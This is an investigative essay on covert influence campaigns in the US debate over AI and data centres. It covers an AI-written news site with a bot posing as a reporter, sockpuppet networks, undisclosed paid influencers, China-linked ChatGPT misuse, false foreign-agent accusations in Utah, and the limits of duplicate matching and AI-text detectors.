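### The Wire by Acutus

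In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, got an email from a reporter named Michael Chen. Chen said he was writing about a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the article's full, rather loaded title and offered Calvin only a written Q&A. Calvin sent a screenshot to Johnston, who explains in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he searched for Chen and found nobody of that name with any public connection to the site.

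In February, the same Chen had contacted PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. He wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 full-length articles in less than four months. It called them "independent reporting" but listed no editors, owners or bylines. Johnston ran all 94 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which classed 69 percent as fully AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human-written.

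Johnston also had evidence that didn't depend on a detector, because the Acutus website was sending the code for its private editing screens to visitors' browsers. One form had a box for background information that the AI would use "when generating questions and writing the story". A button labelled "Generate Story Draft" then produced the article, and another labelled "Regenerate" produced it again. Other parts of the code referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent" that could submit its own interviews. Chen was therefore probably a program, which would explain why he could not offer a phone call.

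A public web address on the site also returned its whole database of stories, along with the internal record of how each one was made. An automated reviewer checked the drafts for style, accurate quotations and sources, and proposed corrections for someone to accept or reject. Some of the corrections kept the earlier wording in a field named "aiOriginalText", which strongly suggests that an AI wrote the original.

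These records also had timestamps. In the median article, 44 seconds passed between the first correction and the last, and somebody published it 10 seconds later. The timestamps don't cover the time before the first correction, when an editor could have read the draft carefully. But the automated reviewer still had 42 of the 94 articles marked "needs_revision" when they were published, so the editing can't have been very careful.

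Some of the people quoted in the articles were real. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. Many other quotations seem to have come from existing web pages. A few were attributed to unnamed Republican strategists and Senate staff, and these suited the article's argument so well that Johnston suspects the operators typed them in.

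Such a site can do harm even with few readers. One Acutus article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, for remarks on his podcast about people burning down data centres. It named the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and reported that Acutus had emailed each of them to ask whether they would keep working with him. To a client, the email would have looked like an ordinary press inquiry about a supplier.

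### Who was behind Acutus?

Johnston has less direct evidence of who ran the site. He found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and a surprising number of the articles were about politics there and in neighbouring Maine. The site had promoted causes that suited Novus's clients, including the drug makers' trade association, and one article quoted Hynes as an outside expert. This makes Novus a good candidate, though Johnston found no contract or registration in its name.

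Novus is linked to the AI industry through Targeted Victory, which Novus's website listed as a client and whose co-founder runs the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston also found that the super PAC's websites shared legal and technical features with those of other Targeted Victory clients. From this he concluded that the super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus. That was too strong for his evidence, because a client of a public relations firm doesn't necessarily pay for everything the firm does. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* described the connection as "not a smoking gun", which seems right. PauseAI went further than Johnston, writing that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI.

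The super PAC Leading the Future then replied that it had not known about Acutus before the article and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended its work with that vendor. The statement, as Obsolete quotes it, doesn't name the vendor or explain what the vendor used the site for, and outsiders can't check whether the super PAC knew.

The mix of subjects also counts against the idea that Acutus was mainly an OpenAI project. Only about 15 percent of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They criticised Anthropic, faulted both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. By Johnston's estimate, more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, and these covered pharmaceuticals, cryptocurrency, property, cinemas, natural gas and several Republican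 Senate campaigns. A public relations firm writing for various clients would have produced a similar mix of articles.

Hardly anyone seems to have read Acutus directly, but its operators may have had other audiences in mind. They offered the articles free to other publishers and made the site easy for AI companies' web crawlers to read, with a file describing it to language models as "independent journalism". A chatbot that picked up the articles could have repeated their claims to people who had never heard of the site, though Johnston doesn't report any case of this.

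Press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* mostly repeated his findings. In August 2026 Acutus was still online but had published nothing since the investigation, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

In June 2026, Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, reported on two anonymous X accounts that seemed to disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Doomers are dumb", which used a mocking name for people who think it could, insulted critics of the industry. "John Doomer" posed as an extreme critic. Obsolete says that Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI.

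John Doomer's posts were full of violent imagery. One replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It appeared two weeks before an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Figures associated with the super PAC Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Altman. If the super PAC's affiliate was behind the account, people on the industry's side were producing some of the rhetoric that their colleagues blamed on their opponents.

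Some of the posts look more like parody. The account boasted, for example, of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' ventilation. Regular followers may well have understood the joke, but a legislator or reporter who saw only a screenshot of the rifle could easily have taken it for a real threat from the AI safety movement, especially since the account was anonymous.

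The headline of Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that the super PAC funded the posts, but the text says only that the accounts had ties to people connected with the super PAC and that almost all the people who spread their content were affiliates, including Vlasto. It adds that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, also amplified the content. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the large technology companies, and its headline claims more than its summary of the evidence supports. Reposting content doesn't show that someone wrote it or paid for it.

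Neither summary says that a language model wrote the posts. In April, Johnston had said that the anonymous account that attacked him used AI-generated posts to give the impression of grassroots opposition to OpenAI's critics. He also documented pornographic bot accounts named Melanie that boosted posts from groups backed by the super PAC. Bots can promote a post without its author's knowledge, so these accounts are weak evidence against the groups they helped.

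### The pro-Nvidia accounts

The largest network of false identities in this debate posted about computer chips. Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, and US export controls limit which of them it may sell to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, identified more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit that had posted thousands of times over the previous year. They generally took Nvidia's side, opposing export controls, playing down chip smuggling, defending the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and attacking Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

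Their most frequent target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter controls. Dozens of the accounts replied to him more than 100 times. They also insulted members of Congress from both parties. One account called Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil", and another answered the House committee on China with "Peabrains".

The evidence of coordination is fairly good. Six accounts defended Huang in nearly the same words, all pointing out that he had said in May that Nvidia's newest chips were not going to China. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80 percent of the accounts, or at least 320, as American, but for nearly all of these it warned that the location might not be accurate. That warning suggests that the user connects through a service that hides their location. It would be strange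 for almost every nurse's aide, day trader and pencil-sketch artist in one group to use such a service, though plenty of honest people do.

The same accounts supported the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. Few Americans who care about chip exports also campaign for that group, so a firm with several clients most likely ran the accounts. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business.

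Even if that is correct, it doesn't identify the client. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Midas Project that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried, so far unsuccessfully, to find their source. Nvidia would benefit from the posts, but so would an investor in the company, a chip reseller or a Chinese buyer.

The quoted posts also don't show that a language model was involved. Messages such as "U r really making me question your competence sir" could just as easily come from a badly paid person with a list of talking points as from a model told to write carelessly. The defences of Huang are nearly identical, which a competent user of a language model would have avoided.

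The network also posted less than its size suggests. A hundred replies to McGuire in a year is about two a week. If the accounts had posted 8,000 times in total, each would have averaged 20 posts on the subject. That volume could still matter under a post with few other replies, where three or four hostile strangers can be mistaken for public opinion.

### Paid influencers

Other campaigns hired people with real names and existing audiences, and hid who had paid them. This deception required no AI or false identities.

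The first concerned the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in suspiciously similar posts in January 2026. Some of them made the same typing errors. Several had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post coordinated messages. No sponsor has come forward, and Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* quotes Model Republic's own caution that it did not know whether Influenceable, or anyone else, had organised the posts. The shared errors are good evidence of copying, but people also copy talking points from allies without being paid.

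The evidence about Build American AI's influencers is much better. SM4, a marketing agency, offered to pay creators for videos about the threat from Chinese AI. The pay could be $5,000 for a single TikTok video. SM4 approached Lorenz, and an employee told her that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". She wrote about the offer in WIRED in May 2026, and several other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces long passages from her article.

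Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of an AI industry super PAC, supplied sample lines for a parent who had "just learned" that China might take her children's data and American jobs. The group first focused on left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, but according to a briefing document, it now also wanted political commentators, business figures and men's lifestyle creators. It paid two mothers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, for videos about keeping AI development in America. Both labelled their videos as advertisements but didn't name the group.

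The largest of these operations ran through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic, found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns in which more than 80 influencers on X promoted particular articles. Dowdell discovered the campaigns by following the influencers' links, which usually passed through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, before opening the article. That address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, which would let a marketing firm count the clicks and pay for them. Many of the links also named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

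Dowdell had other evidence that the firm pays for such clicks. An archived copy of its software included terms under which creators earn a fee for each tracked action, and one influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links openly invited others to sign up. WIRED described the same business in 2022. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links make it very likely that the influencers had a paid arrangement with the firm, but they don't show who paid the firm.

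One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named its sponsor, Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Several promoted Nvidia's interests, including its sales to China, but Dowdell did not show that Nvidia had paid for them. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", so the campaigns should not all be treated as the work of one industry bloc. Only three of the promoted articles favoured caution or safety.

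Some of the articles may also have been paid for. Four of the five from the site Trending Politics were labeled "sponsored" there. Another site, Lyceum, launched in June 2026. In its first two months, every policy editorial without a byline was part of an Urban Legend campaign. A detector rated the account's other editorials as largely AI-generated, which is the only sign of machine writing in the influencer cases.

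Some press coverage was less careful than the investigation. Udinmwen's (2026) headline, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, stated the payments as fact, where Dowdell had written "likely". Radauskas's (2026) headline, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, did the same, but the article's summary called the findings allegations. Udinmwen also gives the influencers a combined 14 million followers, but the real audience was surely smaller, because many people probably follow more than one of them and most followers never see a given post.

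### How much others have confirmed

Only WIRED's report on Build American AI's influencers began entirely outside The Midas Project. In the other cases, outside confirmation comes mainly from people the campaigns approached or organisations responding to the findings. The table summarises the evidence for each campaign.

| Campaign | Did AI write the text? | Did it use false identities? | Who was the sponsor? | Confirmation from outside The Midas Project |
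|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wire by Acutus | Shown for most articles | Almost certainly, in "Michael Chen" | Inferred; Leading the Future says a vendor used the site | PauseAI also heard from Chen; Leading the Future acknowledged the vendor |
| "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" | Not shown | Apparently, in "John Doomer" | Inferred: Build American AI | Lorenz was co-author of the report |
| Pro-Nvidia accounts | Not shown | Very likely, in more than 400 accounts | Unknown | Nvidia says it is aware of the accounts |
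| AI OVERWATCH Act posts | Not shown | No | Unknown | None of the payments |
| Build American AI's influencer videos | Not shown | No | Proved: Build American AI | WIRED reported the campaign independently |
| Urban Legend campaigns | Not shown for the posts | No | Build American AI named in one post; otherwise inferred or unknown | WIRED had described the firm's methods in 2022 |

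## Is opposition to AI being faked?

Some of the opposition is faked. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people in China had used ChatGPT to pose as Americans worried about electricity bills. Some politicians and investors go much further and claim that China is behind the American backlash against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The industry's supporters also complain that wealthy donors have bought the campaign for AI safety rules.

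Someone can oppose a data centre because of the noise and the power lines without having any view on AI regulation. But most of the accusations of fake opposition concern data centres, so most of the evidence does too.

### What the operators asked ChatGPT to write

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.

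OpenAI named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked for short comments in English blaming data centres and AI for higher electricity costs. They focused particularly on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. They wanted the comments to argue that data centres were driving up the auction price and that ordinary households would end up paying. They also asked for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and for captions on generic pictures of the electricity market. X accounts that OpenAI considers probably fake then posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centres.

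The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI also lists specific identities, including mothers, students, clerks and investors, but these come from another of the cluster's projects, which tried to get a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise the country. The same operators tried to harass Chinese dissidents, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them. Data centres were apparently one of several assignments, just as the pro-Nvidia accounts also supported a Sudanese paramilitary group.

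The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", had less to do with AI. Its operators requested comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate several technology industries, including AI. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* describes one in which Trump swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labelled "Global Future". OpenAI also connected this cluster to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. ChatGPT had not written those claims. OpenAI based the connection on the accounts' behaviour, such as reposting the cluster's material.

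OpenAI doesn't report that either cluster asked for arguments in favour of AI safety laws.

### How OpenAI traced the accounts to China

Both sets of operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The script alone would be weak evidence, but they also had ChatGPT edit reports about their work. OpenAI concluded that the first cluster probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how it identified the company's type or its clients.

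The operators of the second cluster used terms typical of China's police and asked for assessments of the risks posed by protests and petitions. One operator called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not determine who employed the operators.

OpenAI has the requests and the answers, so its evidence about who wrote the text is better than any AI-text detector could supply. But outsiders can't see those records. They can read the X posts that OpenAI reproduced, but they have to trust the company about who ordered them. OpenAI also didn't publish how many accounts it banned or how many posts it found.

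OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought of the opposition as foreign. Its report calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. But the report's main conclusion goes against the company's interest, which makes it easier to believe. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the company saw no sign that the operators had succeeded in influencing it.

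OpenAI can only see people who use its own products, so its findings are a minimum. It notes that another Chinese operation has emphasised Chinese models running on local computers, and OpenAI would have no record of what those models wrote.

### Category One on the Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far their material spreads. A "breakout" occurs when people outside the community where the operators planted the material start sharing it. Nimmo devised the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, before he joined OpenAI.

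| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform and does not break out |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on only one |
| Three | It breaks out on several platforms but does not reach the mainstream media |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
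| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. The rating does not seem to fit the first cluster, because OpenAI says elsewhere that material from that cluster appeared on several platforms, which would put it in Category Two even without a breakout. The company may have meant the rating only for the second cluster, since it appears after that cluster's case study.

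OpenAI's report on an influence campaign it attributed to China reached far more people than the campaign itself. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that the report would fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI about foreign meddling. On the day OpenAI published it, Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts against American AI infrastructure.

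### What other researchers found

Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told the US broadcaster NPR, "We haven't found much." In *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Michigan Public's republication of the NPR story, he explains that China controls large numbers of social media bots but that they post little about this topic. Chinese state media focus more on promoting China's own data centres. Linvill can't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thinks China doesn't need to make them because real people already hold these views.

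Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had followed the opposition on several platforms for a year. It told WIRED, for the article *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, that Americans were leading the conversation and that it had found no large or organised campaign traceable to a foreign actor, with two partial exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues and occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images against data centres. Many of the pages' administrators were in Bangladesh, and Graphika suspects that they may only want advertising money.

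404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages posting AI-generated images against data centres, with names like "Life in Texas" and "Life Is Idaho". A typical image shows a message mown into a huge field, with the scenery adapted to each state. The homely page names are misleading. But if the owners only want clicks, they would presumably post about whatever paid best. They are following public anger over data centres, which is hardly evidence that they created it.

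Alethea, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, makes the most detailed case for foreign involvement. Its *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) documents Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity, but says this came on top of "genuine local opposition". Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, examined the examples and found nearly all involved translating, reposting or rewriting American journalism. Accounts that appeared to be pro-Russian shared thermal images from PBS, the American public broadcaster, and Chinese outlets repeated reporting by Reuters and The New York Times.

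A Chinese state newspaper that openly criticises American data centres isn't astroturfing, because readers can see who is speaking. Covert accounts hide their source, so they can deceive readers even when they post accurate articles. Alethea counts both as foreign amplification, which is reasonable for a company tracking what foreign governments want but can give a misleading idea of how much of the activity is fake. It told Richards that its analysis doesn't try to measure impact, but its report warns that the activity could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition".

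X later said its safety team had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The team judged that 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting in a way that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy. So few accounts are hard to reconcile with the headline. X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centres for his AI business, so the company had no obvious reason to understate the number, though it may have missed some accounts.

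### What polls and elections show

We can't infer from the existence of fake accounts how many real people agree with them. A poll is a better test because the pollster chooses whom to ask, so nobody can join the sample by creating an X account.

In March 2026 Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose the construction of an AI data centre where they live. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, notes that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans were opposed, and that fewer people, 53 percent, would oppose a nuclear power plant nearby. A poll by the climate news outlet Heatmap found that about seven in ten opposed data centres near their homes and more than half supported a moratorium on building them.

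Axios cites a poll from Harvard and MIT in which only 32 percent opposed data centres in their area and 40 percent supported them. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 32 and 71 percent. The Harvard and MIT poll may have made it easier to stay neutral, since 28 percent took neither side, and opinion may also have changed between the two surveys. It would be unwise to treat 71 percent as a precise measure of American opinion, but even 32 percent of American adults is more than 80 million people.

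Americans also broadly support regulating AI itself. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Telling a pollster that you favour safety is easy, and the answer doesn't show which bill people would support. But the survey came before the covert campaigns documented since late 2025, so those campaigns can't have produced the result.

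Experiments suggest that machine-written text can change people's opinions, but the foreign posts OpenAI found had almost no audience, so they probably didn't persuade many of the people who answered the later polls.

Voters have also acted on the issue. In Box Elder County, Utah, hundreds of people protested against the Stratos Project, a data centre complex planned for 40,000 acres near the Great Salt Lake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled* that the president of the state senate, one of the project's biggest advocates, lost his bid for re-election in June 2026 after 20 years in the legislature. Two county commissioners who had voted to advance the project lost their primaries. These votes were cast by real people, not bots, though other issues may have contributed to the defeats.

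None of this proves that any particular comment or account is genuine. Popular causes attract fakes too, as net neutrality did. An agency could receive 10,000 forged letters against a data centre that most local people oppose. It should throw out the letters, but it would be wrong to conclude that local people no longer oppose the data centre.

### Have donors bought AI safety advocacy?

The industry's complaint about AI safety groups is mostly about money, not bots. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has long supported AI safety research and policy groups. Politico reported in 2023 that it was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, has publicly offered funding to people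 who make videos and other media about its risks.

AI companies are involved on this side too. Super PACs linked to Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, have spent money on candidates who favour AI rules, including Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future has targeted. Anthropic says it believes in such rules, but it also competes with the companies that fund the other side.

The complaint has some merit. If five organisations give a legislator the same warning but all depend on one donor, their agreement counts for less than it appears to. The same is true of five business groups that share one large member.

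But paying for advocacy doesn't make it fake. Anthropic disclosed its gift to Public First Action, so anyone can take it into account when judging what the group says. The secrecy around the group's other donors is a problem, as it is at Build American AI. A super PAC's public filings don't necessarily reveal the original donors, because they may name only the nonprofit that passed the money on.

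Paid creators are real people, but viewers need to know who is paying them in order to judge what they say. A public grant programme doesn't ensure this, since someone who watches a video about AI risk is unlikely to have read the funder's website. A creator who doesn't name the funder in the video is hiding the sponsor, just as Build American AI's two paid mothers did.

The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators invented the Americans they presented as speakers, who would have been fake even if a sponsor had been disclosed. John Doomer seems to be invented too.

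In May 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, published a report claiming that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together to stop data centres. NPR found that the report offered little direct evidence, and several of the groups it named denied any Chinese funding or involvement. Some of the evidence was Chinese news stories about rising energy costs, which American outlets had also covered at length. House Republicans and the investor behind the Stratos Project cited the report anyway.

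### The "cells" in Utah

That investor was Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian businessman known for the television programme Shark Tank. After the county commissioners approved the project in early May 2026, he claimed that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid and had come by bus, some from outside Utah. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no evidence and that the Salt Lake Tribune's reporting disputed the claim.

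On 11 May he went on Fox Business and accused two Utah organisations of being "cells" working for the Chinese Communist Party: Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit in Salt Lake City, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democrats run for office. He also named people connected with them. He said his staff had looked closely at IP addresses, which can help show where an internet connection is but not who funds an organisation.

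Tax documents reviewed by NPR show that the nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, roughly what it had been for the past decade, so there was no sign of a sudden influx of foreign money. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner at Elevate, said nobody paid the firm for its posts about the data centre. According to the lawsuit she later filed, she had appeared in only one video about it, and Josh Kanter, the nonprofit's founder, had made no public statements about it.

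On 25 June O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China or the Chinese Communist Party funded either organisation or the three people he listed. FOX 13, a Utah television station, reported that he had received a letter from their lawyers before issuing the correction. The next day the Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo read a correction on air, saying that Fox News Media had no such evidence either (transcribed in Media Matters, 2026).

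Kanter, Finlayson and their organisations sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation in July, citing at least ten media appearances. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said he looked forward to examining the plaintiffs' funding. Fox said it had corrected the record on every programme involved and would fight the case. O'Leary still says China is spreading misinformation about data centres. That may well be true on a small scale, given what OpenAI found, but it doesn't support what he said about the plaintiffs.

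### The Justice Department's warning

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a press release about unregistered foreign agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes part of it and explains the two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and disclose the relationship. Section 951 of the federal criminal code punishes certain agents of foreign governments who act without first notifying the attorney general.

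The department's stated reason was that these duties help stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents, false affiliations and covert funding to influence public debate illegally or interfere with official proceedings. That would cover secretly funded campaigns on almost any subject, not only those against data centres.

*Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) presents the release as a threat to opponents of AI. Klippenstein quotes its references to "public demonstrations" and to furthering "the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power. Neither the passages he quotes nor those Wiley quotes mention AI, and he concedes that the department didn't identify any specific protests. His argument depends mainly on timing. Two days earlier, Trump had written of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and had warned traitors to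 beware. In his June letter, Cotton had complained that prosecutors had charged nobody in the alleged anti-AI network under FARA.

The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York that House Republicans have subpoenaed, instead described the release as an attempt to frighten people who oppose the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Its statement, republished by Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement as *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), doesn't mention AI. Klippenstein may be right about what officials had in mind, but his headline goes further than the published wording.

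He also makes the legal duty to notify the government sound wider than it is. The laws apply to people who act as agents of a foreign principal, but he describes them as covering anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals. A retired teacher who objects to a data centre because of her electricity bill isn't China's agent, even if Chinese officials would welcome the project's failure.

The warning was a change of tone. The department had earlier told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under these laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The attorney general had also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had supplied many of the investigations. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta argues that political attacks on this kind of research have made foreign influence harder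 to understand, including in the data centre debate. She helped run an election research project that was a target of such attacks, so she isn't a neutral observer. But if she is right, it has become harder both to find real foreign campaigns and to clear people wrongly accused of joining one.

### How a false accusation silences people

A one-sentence accusation on television that someone is a paid foreign agent can take months to answer, because nobody can easily prove that they have never received secret money. Alliance for a Better Utah had public tax documents that a reporter could check, but most residents who speak at a county meeting have nothing comparable.

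Kanter and Finlayson say in their lawsuit that O'Leary's claims led to lost income, severe distress and continuing threats to their safety. A court has not yet tested their allegations. Neighbours who saw what happened could reasonably decide that complaining about water use wasn't worth the risk, especially if they also heard that the Justice Department was warning demonstrators about criminal liability.

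The accusation can also give officials a reason to ignore people who do speak. A commissioner who believes that nine out of ten protesters came on a paid bus can dismiss what they said about the lake.

In Utah the tactic seems to have failed. Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video that mocked the claim with a hammer and sickle, and in June O'Leary halved the project's total area to 20,000 acres. But the people he named had support from organisations and, soon, lawyers. Nobody has measured how many others kept quiet, which would be difficult because meeting minutes don't record people who stay at home.

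Supporters of the industry can also be wrongly dismissed as fake. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the highest concentrations of data centres in the country, say revenue from the centres has helped them pay for public services and lower property tax rates. A homeowner there who writes in favour of another data centre may simply like the lower tax bill. Claiming without checking that a lobbyist invented her would be as unfair as what O'Leary did to Finlayson.

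## Can machine-written comments be detected?

Officials can often recognise long machine-written comments that nobody has tried to disguise. Being sure about a single short comment is much harder. The main methods are matching repeated text, running an AI-text detector, checking for a watermark, and examining how the comments arrived.

Close reading is an unreliable way to detect machine-written comments. The volunteers who read Weiss's Idaho comments did about as well as chance. Professional readers did somewhat better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), in which five admissions officers at an American master's programme each judged up to 100 application essays. Their ratings would correctly pick the AI essay from a pair containing one AI and one human essay about 70 percent of the time, assuming a commercial detector labelled the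 essays correctly.

### Matching repeated text

Duplicate-matching software typically starts by removing minor differences, such as those in capitalization and punctuation. It then cuts each comment into short overlapping runs of words, counts how many runs two comments share, and groups comments that share more than a chosen proportion of them.

The sentence "This rule will hurt small businesses like mine" contains five runs of four consecutive words. Changing "hurt" to "harm" breaks four of them, so the two versions barely match. In a 300-word letter, the same change breaks only four of 297 runs, and the software would still group the two letters. A campaign has to change words throughout a letter to escape simple matching. The mail-merge program in the net neutrality docket did that, though Kao still caught its comments by their shared structure.

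Jensen reports in *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a method from his University of Oklahoma project identified duplicates with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 85 to 87 percent for existing methods. But he also says ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can produce 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes, and if a model writes each comment afresh, there are no duplicates to detect.

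Matching wording can prove that comments have a common source, but not that a machine wrote them or that the signers are fake, because a legitimate mass comment campaign produces the same matches. Software can also group comments by argument instead of wording, which would help staff read a large docket. But a shared argument is weak evidence of coordination, since people who dislike a rule for the same reason will naturally make the same argument.

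### How an AI-text detector works

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Models tend to choose predictable words, so these detectors treated predictable text as machine-written. But many people also write predictably, especially in a second language.

Pangram, the detector that Johnston ran on Acutus, learns from examples instead. To train it, Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company that makes it, collected human texts and had language models write a close counterpart, or "mirror", of each. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart. They then looked for human texts that the network still got wrong, made mirrors of those, and trained it again. This should reduce how often it mistakes human writing for machine writing.

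The finished detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, but makes it miss more machine-written text. Pangram also scores a long document in segments, so the Technology Policy Institute could see that only part of a satellite company's filing looked machine-written.

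A detector's flag is only a statistical judgement. Plagiarism software can show the passage that someone copied, but an AI detector has no such evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. That makes it hard for an accused commenter to rebut the accusation.

### Vendors' claims and independent tests

Vendors report very low error rates. Emi and Spero claimed that Pangram's error rates were more than 38 times lower than those of other leading commercial detectors. The company also advertises a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, according to veryfineprint's blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors*.

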